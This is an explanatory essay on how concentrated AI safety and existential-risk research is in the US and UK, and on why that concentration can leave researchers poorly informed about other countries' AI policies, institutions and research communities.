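# How AI safety researchers learn about AI research and policy in other countries

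## What does it mean to know another country's AI policy and research?

AI safety research is work on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because people lose control of the systems. Much of it is technical. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists areas such as system evaluations, the assessment of loss-of-control risk, and checks on whether a system works as specified. The rest concerns governance, meaning the laws, standards and international agreements that might reduce the risk. Studies define the field differently, so an estimate of its size is hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

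An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002 with a similar definition. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of the death of a large share of humanity, or of a comparable worldwide loss of well-being. Researchers disagree about how large that share must be, and *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025) lists thresholds from 10 million deaths to a quarter of the world's population. A bad pandemic would meet the lowest threshold, but even the 1918 influenza, which killed 5.4 percent of the world's population by the highest estimate, falls short of the widely used threshold of 10 percent.

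Terms also change meaning between research communities. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report whose writing group is mostly from institutions in Beijing, puts "Catastrophic and Existential Risks" under one heading and defines them as major consequences that are widespread, hard to reverse and "potentially" a threat to humanity's long-term survival. This definition is looser than the one a reader from Oxford or Berkeley is used to.

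Sundaram and Mani write that the academic study of these risks grew after 2000 around a few institutes, nearly all of them British or American: the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford (2005, since closed), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (both 2011), and the Future of Life Institute (2014). Jehn, Engler and colleagues found in *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025) that authors in the United States and the United Kingdom still contribute around 60 percent of the field's publications.

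AI safety researchers make recommendations about the policies and institutions of countries where few of them have worked. The policies include each country's laws, strategies, standards and pending proposals on AI, and how officials apply them. The institutions are the ministries, regulators, courts, companies, universities and civil groups that make, apply or influence those policies. An outsider who knows the documents well can feel well informed while knowing almost nothing about the people involved.

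### Five levels of knowledge

The five levels below are a working division, devised for this purpose rather than borrowed from the literature:

1. the text of the rules;
2. which bodies hold power over AI, and what kind of power;
3. how those bodies reach their decisions;
4. what officials enforce;
5. what local researchers work on and believe.

The text of a country's AI policy is by far the easiest part to get from abroad. Governments publish their laws because people have to be able to obey them. Gazettes and statute databases are often online, and translation software can handle most of them, so researchers can read them without travelling or having local contacts. For example, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the rules on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks,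 in twenty jurisdictions that host no developer of frontier AI (the most capable such systems at a given time). Five researchers gathered and coded the rules in under eight weeks, using language models for part of the extraction. They found 101 relevant instruments containing 382 provisions. Nobody on the team read Arabic, German, Hebrew or Korean well enough, so they used AI-assisted translation for those languages and had local experts resolve the discrepancies.

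Even at this level, a reader can mistake a document's legal status. Only 22 percent of those provisions are in binding law, and most of the ones written in mandatory language are not. A translated sentence containing "must" may come from a statute, a ministry's guideline or a bill that never leaves committee.

To learn which bodies hold power, a researcher needs their founding statutes, mandates, budgets and staff numbers. Schwab and colleagues counted 144 bodies named in the texts they mapped. Thirty-one of these exist specifically for AI, and only four of those can enforce anything. One of the four, Kenya's Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner, exists only in a bill before parliament. Nearly half of all 144 bodies hold enforcement powers, so ministries and older regulators that took on AI later hold most of the power. A foreign researcher who looks for the agency with "AI"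 in its name will probably find one without enforcement powers. The count covers powers on paper, not whether a body has the staff or money to use them, and it omits bodies that are active in practice but not mentioned in any mapped text.

It is harder still to learn how a country reaches its decisions. The most useful evidence comes from conversations with people who took part, though successive drafts, replies to consultations, committee records and budget fights also help. Public sources give only an outline. For example, the World Internet Conference used 130 detailed indicators and publicly available information to assess how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI. One indicator covers the meetings and outputs of the national coordinating body, and its source is that body's own website. The website can show that ministries met, but not which ones objected or what the others gave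 up to get their agreement.

Enforcement leaves more records, such as penalty decisions, investigation notices, product suspensions and court files. These records are useful, but they miss pressure that never reaches a formal decision. Schwab and colleagues' mapping lists no binding law on general-purpose AI in Japan, only guidance and a strategy. Their Japanese interviewee explained that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", and that compliance works through procurement and bidding. In Chile, an interviewee said that industry first resisted a recommendation from the consumer agency, but that the recommendation has since led chatbots on commercial sites to identify themselves as AI. In the United Arab Emirates, an expert reviewer pointed out that a bank risks its licence if it ignores the central bank's non-binding guidance note.

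These three accounts rest on very few people, and the interviewees are anonymous, so outsiders can't easily check them. Still, the accounts are consistent with one another, and Schwab and colleagues concede that coding texts alone could not have revealed the Japanese pattern. They held interviews for only three of the twenty jurisdictions, so we don't know how many of the other seventeen have a similar pattern.

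Learning what local researchers work on and believe requires different evidence, including papers and theses in the local language, workshop programmes, grant calls, surveys, and long acquaintance with the researchers. The World Internet Conference's indicator for domestic safety research relies on a computer-science bibliography and a preprint server, so it covers only part of what researchers publish and reveals little about what worries them. Sundaram and Mani add that much work on extreme risks appears in reports, forum posts and informally shared documents that a database search would miss, and that very few institutions anywhere explicitly use the terms "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk". For the same reasons, their own statement that no institution in Asia or Africa explicitly focuses on these risks may overlook institutions that study them under other names.

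### An invented example: the promised regulator

Suppose a fictional country, Arvenia, publishes a national AI strategy. The digital ministry wrote it, the cabinet approved it, and an English version is online. In it, the government promises to create an independent AI Safety Authority within two years. A researcher abroad finds the document while listing regulators that could join an international scheme for reporting AI incidents.

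| Level | What the researcher can infer | What would be a mistake to infer | What evidence would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the rules | The cabinet has committed itself in public to a regulator, with a date | Arvenia has an AI law; "authority" in the translation means a body that can impose fines | The original wording; a bill or decree |
| Who holds power | The digital ministry had charge of the draft | The Authority exists; or nobody has power over AI until it does | A founding statute, a budget line, the mandates of older regulators |
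| How decisions come about | The strategy got through cabinet | The ministries agree on the Authority's powers; parliament will vote for them | Consultation replies, budget papers, interviews |
| What officials enforce | Nothing | Companies follow safety rules; or companies follow none | Penalty decisions, licence conditions, accounts from firms and supervisors |
| Local research and belief | Officials find "safety" a useful word | Arvenian scientists study loss of control; or none of them do | Local papers, theses, workshops, conversation |

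Readers can usually err in either direction. A credulous reader lists Arvenia's announced regulator as if it were already working. A sceptical reader sees a strategy with no law behind it and concludes that AI in Arvenia is ungoverned, when the telecoms regulator may have been putting pressure on AI companies for years. The accurate entry is "announced, not established; existing powers unknown".

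South Africa's cabinet approved a draft national AI policy on 25 March 2026, according to *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) from SAnews, the government's news agency. The draft would have set up several new watchdogs, including a dedicated commission, as Semafor reported in *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026). By 26 April the communications minister had withdrawn it because its reference list contained fictitious sources. A foreign survey completed in early April could have described the planned commission accurately and been out of date by May. Schwab and colleagues, who searched that summer and had a local expert check the result, found no South African instrument within their scope.

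### What risk researchers' proposals take for granted

Such mistakes matter more because risk researchers don't only describe the world but also propose treaties, standards, shared testing and incident reporting. Each of these depends on particular institutions existing in other countries and acting when needed.

Incident reporting is the clearest case. The World Internet Conference recommends common reporting fields, specialist contact points across borders, and response deadlines. These measures need someone in the other country who receives the report and may act on it. The conference judged that 6 of the 24 countries it assessed have relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, and 7 have them for notifying other countries, sharing cases and running joint exercises. Schwab and colleagues found that 8 of 20 jurisdictions, including Canada and Switzerland, have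 no duty to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI. Of the 27 reporting provisions they did find, 19 state no consequence for failing to report. Even reports that arrive might not be comparable, since *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) documents inconsistent ways of defining, categorising and monitoring incidents.

Countries test AI systems jointly through AI safety institutes, which are government-backed bodies that test advanced systems and study their risks. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have such an institute or an equivalent. Schwab and colleagues report that no safety or evaluation institute in their sample has enforcement powers, but they also list the European Union's AI Office among four AI-specific bodies that do, which seems inconsistent. If a joint test finds a dangerous capability, the institute will in most places have to persuade another body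 to act. The outcome depends on that body, so a proposal for joint testing is incomplete if it doesn't name it.

Numerical standards are easy to translate, but comparing them requires knowing their values and the conditions attached to them. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations, though the developer can contest this. South Korea's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26, and applies only if the model also meets a state-of-the-art test and a severity test. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations therefore falls under the European presumption but below the Korean threshold. Telling a standards committee only that both "have a compute threshold" would be accurate but misleading.

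Knowing what a policy requires is especially important for treaties, because it is easy to count signatures without checking what they commit a country to. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, open for signature since September 2024, is the only binding international treaty on AI. Eight of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied negotiated or signed it, but none of them thereby took on a duty aimed at general-purpose models. A stricter treaty, such as one that banned a capability, would need people in each member state with the legal right to inspect developers and the technical skill to understand what they found.

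Such proposals often aim to create the missing institutions rather than rely on them, but that makes local knowledge more necessary. People in the other country have to draft the statute, find the money and overrule the ministry that would lose by it, and a researcher can't learn who they are from the text of a strategy.

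## How concentrated is research on AI safety and existential risk?

The figure of around 60 percent for authors in the United States and the United Kingdom comes from a search for two English phrases. On 3 July 2024, Jehn and colleagues searched OpenAlex, a free database of scholarly works, for "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" in titles, abstracts and, where available, full texts. The search returned 3,437 documents. Some were unrelated to humanity's survival, because "existential risk" can also describe a threat to an industry or a single patient.

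To find the relevant documents, the team used bibliographic coupling, a method that treats two documents as similar when they cite the same works. References shared by hundreds of documents count for little, so a famous book doesn't make unrelated papers look similar. Software then sorted the documents into clusters. The team discarded documents that had almost no references in common with the rest, then read titles and abstracts and removed clusters on other subjects. The 1,105 documents they kept for review fall into ten clusters, including AI, climate change, pandemics and food security. Only about a quarter of each year's publications focus on AI, so the 60 percent describes research on catastrophes in general, and the American and British share of AI research could be higher or lower.

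Authors in Germany, Australia and Canada also contribute substantially. The vast majority of authors work in OECD countries, a group of mostly wealthy states that doesn't include China, India or any African country. The field produces only around 150 documents a year, and many of its most prolific authors work or worked at just four organisations. One institute opening or closing could therefore noticeably change a country's share.

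### A much broader count

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counts AI safety research alone but defines it very broadly. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that about 45,000 AI safety articles were published from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2 percent of all AI research. ETO also published an earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, and a later one, the *AI safety* page of its Research Almanac. The table gives the percentage of articles with at least one author at an organisation in each place.

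| Years | Articles | US | Europe | China | US, top-cited tenth | Europe, top-cited tenth | China, top-cited tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40 | 19 | 12 | 58 | 15 | 20 |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30 | 18 | 12 | 44 | 17 | 18 |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 (worked out from the shares) | 21 | no total | 12 | 30 | no total | 16 |

The United Kingdom has 4 percent in the latest edition, so American and British authors together appear on at most a quarter of the articles, far below the 60 percent that Jehn and colleagues found.

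The apparent halving of the American share in two years shouldn't be read as a trend, because the data behind the table must have changed. Thirty percent of 45,000 is 13,500 American articles for 2018 to 2023, but ETO lists only 11,829 for 2019 to 2024. The number should have gone up, since the later window replaces 2018 with 2024 and American output grew by 66 percent between 2019 and 2024. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* explains that in 2025 ETO rebuilt its records of where authors work. It added more than 3.5 million country affiliations, corrected others, and warned that some counts would fall. It also stopped using Web of Science, a commercial database, and lost about 7 percent of its publications, though it found the loss to be fairly even across regions.

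Growth within a single edition is safer to interpret, since the same methods apply to every year. Between 2019 and 2024, Chinese output grew by 365 percent and Indian output by 1,481 percent. China's 12 percent is a six-year average, so its 2024 share was probably higher. India ranks fifth overall, with 2,327 articles. No African or Latin American country is among the ten largest producers.

### Why the two counts disagree

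Most of the gap probably comes from what the two teams counted. Jehn and colleagues searched for people who use a particular vocabulary. That vocabulary spread from a few British and American institutes, so a search for it tends to find those institutes and their collaborators.

ETO's definition has no such origin. Under ETO's *How we define AI safety*, an article counts if its main subject is getting AI systems to do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. This includes work on alignment with human values, explainability, unwanted bias, and robustness to corrupted or unfamiliar data. An article testing whether a car's camera can recognise a snow-covered road sign may qualify, even if it has nothing to do with existential risk. ETO would leave out an article about how AI might eventually destabilise certain governments, and it is less likely to include research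 on public policy. Its count therefore includes a good deal that a risk researcher would consider irrelevant and leaves out some work they would consider central.

A machine-learning classifier applies the definition. According to ETO's *Documentation*, staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked which were relevant to AI safety. Other researchers independently marked 256 of them and agreed with the first reader 75 percent of the time. ETO then trained a model to reproduce these judgments. In a test, the model flagged 79.8 percent of the articles that staff had marked relevant, and 73.1 percent of the articles it flagged were relevant. If those rates held across the whole database, about 33,000 of the 45,000 flagged articles would be relevant, and the true total would be about 41,000. The wrongly flagged and missed articles would nearly offset each other in the total,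 but not necessarily in each country's count.

A narrower definition gives a far smaller field. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to 2026 at three leading machine-learning conferences. A language model sorted them by title and abstract, with separate categories for fairness and for reliability and explainability, all of which ETO counts as safety. It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2 percent, as safety papers. The conferences' selectivity also helps explain why this count is so far below ETO's tens of thousands.

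Research can also be more concentrated in one part of a field than across the whole. *Whose fairness?* (2026) covers AI bias research, which falls within ETO's definition. By the first author's country, the United States accounts for 48.7 percent of papers, while China and the United Kingdom have about 7 percent each. The Gini coefficient across the 52 contributing countries is 0.78, on a scale from 0 (every country publishes equally) to 1 (a single country publishes everything). Including the roughly 140 countries with no papers would raise the coefficient to about 0.94.

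For policy research, which ETO largely omits, *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (2025) ranks the United States first, followed by China, the United Kingdom and Australia. The ranking is based on small numbers. For example, the United States and China each have 13 publications on AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. A few papers could change the order of countries on any one topic, but China is evidently more than a marginal contributor.

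### Citations

Citations are a rough guide to whose work other researchers use. Dividing a country's share of the top-cited tenth by its share of all articles shows whether its articles reach that tenth more often than average. For 2018 to 2023 the results are:

- United States: 44 / 30 ≈ 1.5
- China: 18 / 12 = 1.5
- Europe: 17 / 18 ≈ 0.9

A ratio of 1.5 means that about 15 percent of a country's articles are among the top-cited 10 percent for their year. ETO rounds its percentages, so China's true ratio could be between 1.4 and 1.6, and there is no sign of a real difference between its ratio and that of the United States. The United States therefore has more highly cited articles than China mainly because it has more articles overall.

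Europe's ratio of 0.9 puts it further behind the United States and China than a comparison with 1 would suggest. The three regions' shares add up to 60 percent of all articles and 79 percent of the top-cited ones, so their combined ratio is about 1.3 rather than 1. One likely reason is that ETO counts a joint article once for every country involved, and international collaborations tend to attract more citations. Another is that articles with no recorded country remain in the total, and obscure articles are probably more likely to have incomplete records.

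The latest edition gives actual counts for individual countries, so the proportion can be calculated directly for the eight countries that ETO lists in both of its top tens:

| Country | Articles, 2019–2024 | In the top-cited tenth | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 1,186 | 230 | 19.4 |
| Canada | 1,486 | 209 | 14.1 |
| United States | 11,829 | 1,643 | 13.9 |
| China | 6,772 | 916 | 13.5 |
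| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 313 | 12.7 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 264 | 10.2 |
| Italy | 1,047 | 100 | 9.6 |
| India | 2,327 | 100 | 4.3 |

A single figure for Europe hides clear differences among the European countries. Joint work with larger countries may explain much of Australia's high position. ETO ranks each article only against others from the same year, so the recency of India's articles alone doesn't explain its low percentage.

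These figures don't measure quality. The United States has the most authors, and if researchers tend to cite colleagues they know, American articles will collect more citations for that reason alone. The figures also don't show who is citing whom, or how much an article influenced government. An article that nobody outside China cites might still have shaped a Chinese standard. If Chinese researchers send their strongest work to English-language journals and conferences, the English filter makes China's ratio higher than it would be with all of its research included.

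### Work in other languages

Both studies depend on English. A Spanish-language paper on "riesgo existencial" would appear in Jehn and colleagues' results only if it also contained one of their two English phrases. ETO requires an English title or abstract. Its *Documentation* says that Chinese policies have made Chinese-language publication data difficult to obtain, that the restriction excludes a significant amount of research, and that readers should be especially careful with figures on China.

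OpenAlex has a further problem with Chinese research. China's output in the database rose to match America's by 2011 and then fell steeply until 2016, but neither Web of Science nor its rival Scopus shows such a fall. In *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex*, Zheng, Miao and colleagues (2025) traced the fall to a loss of papers from CNKI, China's largest bibliographic database. From 2003 to 2011, CNKI supplied around 60 to 70 percent of the Chinese papers they examined, but by 2016 it supplied 1.6 percent. They also checked the 50 largest institutions that OpenAlex assigned to China, in case some were foreign, and found that all were Chinese.

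OpenAlex labeled all of these papers as English, but 99 percent of a sample from CNKI were in Chinese. OpenAlex identifies a paper's language from the title and abstract, and many Chinese journals provide both in English. *Evaluating the Linguistic Coverage of OpenAlex* (2024) estimates that 68 percent of the articles in OpenAlex are in English, not the 75 percent labeled as English, and that there are twice as many Chinese articles as the labels show. OpenAlex is still a better choice than Web of Science, where 96.4 percent of articles are in English.

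The existential risk literature that Jehn and colleagues studied grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, so most of it dates from the years when OpenAlex took almost nothing from CNKI. Even a Chinese paper with a suitable English abstract could easily have been missing from OpenAlex.

If ETO's latest count missed about 5,100 Chinese articles, China would be level with the United States. The missed articles would then make up 43 percent of all China's AI safety articles. That is a large share, but it isn't absurd for a country whose researchers often publish in their own language. The ranking of the two countries under a broad definition is therefore uncertain.

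The 60 percent figure is harder to overturn. The share would fall to 50 percent if, for every 100 documents found, a search had missed another 20, all by authors outside the United States and the United Kingdom. It would fall to 40 percent if the search had missed 50. Translating the search terms would probably find some of these, but not work on the same topics under other names.

Results for other topics also suggest that the English filter isn't the only reason for China's lower share of safety research. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, which uses the same database and years, reports that Chinese authors appear on 19 percent of articles about autonomous systems, slightly more than American authors, and on 15 percent of articles about AI in medicine. They appear on 12 percent of safety articles. For language to explain the difference, Chinese researchers would have to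 publish a much larger share of their safety work in Chinese than of their work on autonomous systems. Perhaps they do, since safety is closer to domestic regulation, but a real difference in what researchers work on seems at least as likely.

Comparing China's share of AI safety research with its share of all AI research is less reliable because the two figures come from different datasets and periods. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) puts China's share of all AI research at 35.91 percent in 2025, three times ETO's figure for safety. A direct count of Chinese safety work would be better, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, keeps a dataset of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety.

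Including some of the missing work would increase the measured concentration. The forum posts that databases miss include much of the technical work on advanced AI, as Jehn and colleagues point out. These posts are mostly in English, and many of the people who write them probably work in the United States or Britain. Companies also keep some of their research private. The omissions can therefore make research look either more or less concentrated than it is, but only the missing foreign-language work would give an English-speaking researcher the false impression that nobody elsewhere is working on the problem.

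### Workplaces, money and jobs

These studies record where authors work, not where they come from. ETO assigns an article to a country if at least one author lists an organisation there. A professor who moves from Texas to Tokyo starts to count for Japan, even if she doesn't speak Japanese, and a researcher who grew up in Lagos and works in Oxford counts for the United Kingdom. A field concentrated in two countries can therefore still include people who know many other countries well, but bibliometric data can't show how many.

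Conferences on global catastrophic risk are also concentrated, taking place almost exclusively in the United Kingdom and the United States, according to Jehn and colleagues. Funding is concentrated too. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* counts 120 papers that credit Open Philanthropy, an American funder, in their acknowledgments, and 10 that credit the next most common philanthropic funder. Open Philanthropy also paid for Jehn and colleagues' study. But an American grant can support a researcher anywhere, so the acknowledgments don't show which countries the money goes to.

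In the same data, safety research appears to be spreading beyond the organisations devoted to it. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a link to an organisation or funder on a list of known safety groups, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Any safety organisations missing from the list would be counted as outsiders. A paper from outside these groups may also still come from an American university.

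Jobs are harder to count, but the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British organisation, says in its *Annual Report 2025* that people who had been through its programmes went on to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute, among other places. GovAI had opened a new office in London and planned a larger presence in Washington. Organisations tend to mention their most impressive placements, so the list doesn't show how many GovAI alumni work elsewhere.

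## Why would concentration leave researchers ignorant of other countries?

A researcher in Oxford can read a Korean statute online and telephone a lawyer in Seoul, so if she knows little about Korea, her location can't be the only reason. Concentration must cause ignorance through more specific mechanisms, and six are plausible: language, personal networks, travel, closed databases, political limits on contact, and assumptions that a small community shares without noticing. Some have much better evidence than others, and several would operate even if the field were spread evenly around the world.

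### Language

Much of the evidence on language traces back to one person, Andrew Ng, who was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. *The Atlantic* article *China's Artificial-Intelligence Boom* (Zhang, 2017) reports his recollection that Chinese write-ups of the talks at a conference in Barcelona circulated right away, but he never found any in English. The article describes a language asymmetry in which Chinese researchers usually speak English and can follow what English speakers publish, while English speakers are much less likely to have access to work in Chinese.

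*Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) presents that explanation as a quotation from Ng, but it is the reporter's paraphrase. The reporter quotes Ng as saying that China has "a fairly deep awareness" of the English-speaking world and that the opposite isn't true. Ng was talking about machine learning rather than policy. He also had an interest in the matter, since one of his examples was that Google and Microsoft got more publicity than Baidu for similar results.

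There is some evidence that the asymmetry extends to governance. A 2017 book on AI strategy from the technology company Tencent analysed ethics and governance in depth but received little coverage in English, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues. Jeffrey Ding, who led GovAI's work on China, started the ChinAI newsletter to translate such material (TechNode, *China Tech Talk 76*, 2019). Ding told 80,000 Hours that Chinese strategists in 2017 thought China was behind because the Obama administration had issued three white papers on AI the year before (*Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong*). At least some of them were evidently following American policy documents.

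But many Western observers had concluded from China's 2017 plan that their own countries needed to catch up with China. Both sides had read each other's documents without learning how much they meant in practice, and each thought it was losing. Chinese scholars at a 2019 workshop that ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues convened also said that people in China tend to focus on the United States when they think about the West, and so miss how far American and European privacy rules differ. The scholars were describing Chinese perceptions in general rather than those of AI researchers, but if knowing English were enough to understand other countries, people who read English should rarely make this mistake.

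Translation software has also improved since 2017, and Schwab and colleagues relied on it for four languages. The remaining difficulty is knowing that a document exists and is worth translating, and spreading the field to Canada and Australia would not help with that.

### Personal networks

People learn a lot about a government informally, for example when a colleague mentions over lunch that a bill won't pass. Researchers in a field that is concentrated in a few cities will hear this kind of news mainly about the countries they come from or work with.

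Jehn and colleagues write that the field's concentration in a few organisations makes it difficult for many researchers outside the United States and the United Kingdom to start working on catastrophic risks. This is plausible, partly because they found no journal that covers the whole field, so newcomers can't easily join by reading and submitting to one. However, they don't measure the difficulty. For further consequences, they refer readers to Sundaram, Maas and Beard (2022), in *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies*. Sundaram is also one of Jehn's co-authors, so the two works aren't independent. Jehn and colleagues' data also suggest that AI may be more open than other topics, because a small group of authors wrote most of the documents on the field's foundations and on food security, but not most of those on AI.

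The more a group's members share the same contacts, the fewer people the group can learn from. Suppose, for illustration, that an institute has 50 researchers and each has a 2 percent chance of knowing someone in Indonesia's communications ministry. If their acquaintances are independent, the chance that at least one of them has a contact there is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent. If they all went to the same universities and share the same friends, the chance could be close to 2 percent. Hiring 50 more people from the same circle might therefore add few new contacts.

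Tight networks may also be worse at catching their own errors. *Enriching meta-analyses through scoping review, bibliometrics, and alternative impact metrics* (2023) cites research in other fields which found that centralised groups of collaborators, with shared authors and similar protocols, produced less replicable findings than decentralised ones. This evidence is only suggestive, because replicating an experiment is quite different from understanding a government ministry.

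### Travel

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence scheduled its 2017 meeting in New Orleans for late January, which clashed with Chinese New Year. Zhang reports that the organisers postponed it by a week, and eventually moved it to San Francisco, because it couldn't go ahead without Chinese researchers. A country with six researchers in the field wouldn't have had this influence, but China and the United States had nearly equal numbers of accepted papers that year.

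The visitors probably also learn more from such a meeting than the hosts do. A Chinese researcher who spends a week in San Francisco sees how American colleagues and companies work, while the Americans learn only what she chooses to tell them. Holding conferences in the hubs could therefore add to the asymmetry Ng described.

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues list distance and immigration restrictions among the practical barriers to cooperation but give no figures for either. For example, from June 2020, US Presidential Proclamation 10043 barred graduate students and researchers from entering on student or exchange visas if they had certain ties to organisations supporting China's "military-civil fusion" strategy. Such a ban deprives Americans of colleagues they could have learned from, but it doesn't stop them from visiting Beijing.

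Travel probably explains ignorance of poorer countries better than it explains ignorance of China. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues, a large majority of the most prominent conferences on AI ethics and governance by 2020 had taken place in North America, Europe or East Asia, some of them in Beijing. Someone could have attended most of these without going to Africa or Latin America.

### Closed databases

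Translation software doesn't help when researchers can't access a document. In March 2023, university libraries outside mainland China began warning readers that the Chinese database CNKI would suspend foreign access to some of its collections from 1 April. These included dissertations, conference proceedings and statistical yearbooks. CNKI attributed the suspension to Chinese rules on sending data abroad. Press reports that spring described similar limits at Wind, a financial-data company whose records foreigners used for research on Chinese firms.

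The dissertations and proceedings matter most for AI safety, because they show what younger researchers are working on before any of it reaches an English-language journal. Subscriptions differ and their terms may have changed since 2023, so a researcher in 2026 would do better to ask her library what it can currently open than to assume that access is still cut off or has been restored.

The geographic concentration of safety research didn't cause these restrictions, and a library in Nairobi probably has no better access than one in Cambridge. A colleague in mainland China could read the thesis and describe it to a researcher abroad, if both were comfortable with that.

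### Political limits on contact

The colleague might have good reason to refuse. China's revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since July 2023, covers documents and data related to national security and national interests, which is broad enough to worry someone asked to send an unpublished industry survey abroad. In the United States, NSPM-33, a presidential memorandum on research security from January 2021, directed agencies to make federally funded researchers disclose their foreign funding and appointments. A cautious professor may find it simpler to avoid such ties, even though the disclosure requirement doesn't prohibit them.

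Several participants at the 2019 workshop said they had attended or knew of meetings about the geopolitics of Chinese AI whose organisers had excluded Chinese participants. The workshop's rules prevented anyone from identifying the speakers, and some may have been repeating what they had heard, so outsiders can't tell how common this was. Nobody from China would be at such a meeting to correct a basic error about the country.

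ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues think that academics can talk to foreign colleagues more openly than people in industry or government can. If so, political limits will affect AI safety more as its researchers take jobs at AI companies and government institutes. These limits don't explain why a researcher in London would know little about Brazil, since no comparable rules restrict contact between British and Brazilian researchers.

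### Shared assumptions

A small community might also build its own outlook into its analysis. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, make the fullest version of this argument, and they made it from inside the field: Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. They call the field's most influential outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and trace it to three beliefs:

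- transhumanism, which holds that there is value in exploring ways of living beyond the human, such as digital minds;
- total utilitarianism, which holds that we should maximise the total amount of well-being, whoever has it and whenever they live;
- strong longtermism, which holds that in some situations we ought to choose whatever we expect to be best for the very long-run future.

Together these beliefs affect what counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom's list of existential risks includes a permanent failure to reach technological maturity, roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. Cremer and Kemp point out that, by this definition, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress, just as it would if a nuclear war killed everyone. Two researchers could therefore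 agree on every fact about a law that slows AI development and still disagree about whether it reduces existential risk.

Cremer and Kemp's evidence that this outlook is rare is indirect. In one survey, 23.6 percent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family of views that includes utilitarianism. A 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association found that 90 percent were men and that the median age was in the early thirties. Neither survey covers the general public or existential risk researchers. Cremer and Kemp accept that nobody knows how many people would agree with transhumanist ideas if asked.

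The 2024 version of *Democratising Risk* says that most of the field is in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and that it depends heavily on very rich donors. But a department of total utilitarians is as unrepresentative of the city of Oxford as it is of Jakarta, and hiring total utilitarians in Jakarta wouldn't change that. Much of the problem the paper describes comes from how the field selects people, rather than where they live. The problem is also mainly about values, so someone with all three beliefs could still know Indonesian law very well, though she may be less likely to think it worth learning.

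Sundaram, Maas and Beard are more tentative. They ask how diverse the field is and how greater diversity could help it, but offer no definitive answers and describe representation and accountability as open debates. Their article is good evidence that people in the field took the problem seriously, but much weaker evidence that the problem has led to particular mistakes.

Cremer and Kemp anticipate the reply that scholars only explore ideas and don't need to represent anyone. They answer that the field seeks political influence and already has some. For example, a report by the UN Secretary-General refers to existential risks, and Boris Johnson, as British prime minister, cited the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord.

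Another possible reply is that the field has since broadened. Jehn and colleagues found that documents on foundations and governance were more dominant from 2000 to 2010, and that research has since spread more evenly across topics. Their AI cluster includes papers arguing that existential risk from AI is overstated. However, a broader range of topics doesn't necessarily mean a broader range of values, since a person can study food security for longtermist reasons.

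In May 2023, the Oxford and Cambridge institutes held a workshop on pluralism that led to the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (Futerman and colleagues, 2023). The 18 signatories argue that evidence on existential risk is so sparse that several starting assumptions may be equally reasonable, so the field should pursue many approaches. They want more opportunities for people outside the United States and Northern Europe. They also admit that this would take time and money, cause more conflict, and make quick agreement harder. Half of the signatories list a British university, and none lists an institution in Asia or Africa.

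The first replies to the statement on an online forum were partly hostile. One commenter asked which views deserved more attention and which should remain rare. Another argued that the signatories only wanted left-wing kinds of diversity, because a field that really valued difference would also recruit Trump supporters and people who want China to invade Taiwan. Futerman, the statement's principal author, replied that this misread both the text and the people who signed it.

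A researcher who wants to predict Chinese policy needs to understand people who think China should take Taiwan, whether or not she would want them as colleagues. A field could become much more diverse by its own standards and still have nobody who can explain how these people think.

### Researchers from other countries inside the hubs

Researchers can work where the field is concentrated and still know other countries well, most obviously when they belong to a large diaspora. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) counts as an American paper because all four authors have posts at American universities, but they state in it that they all grew up in India.

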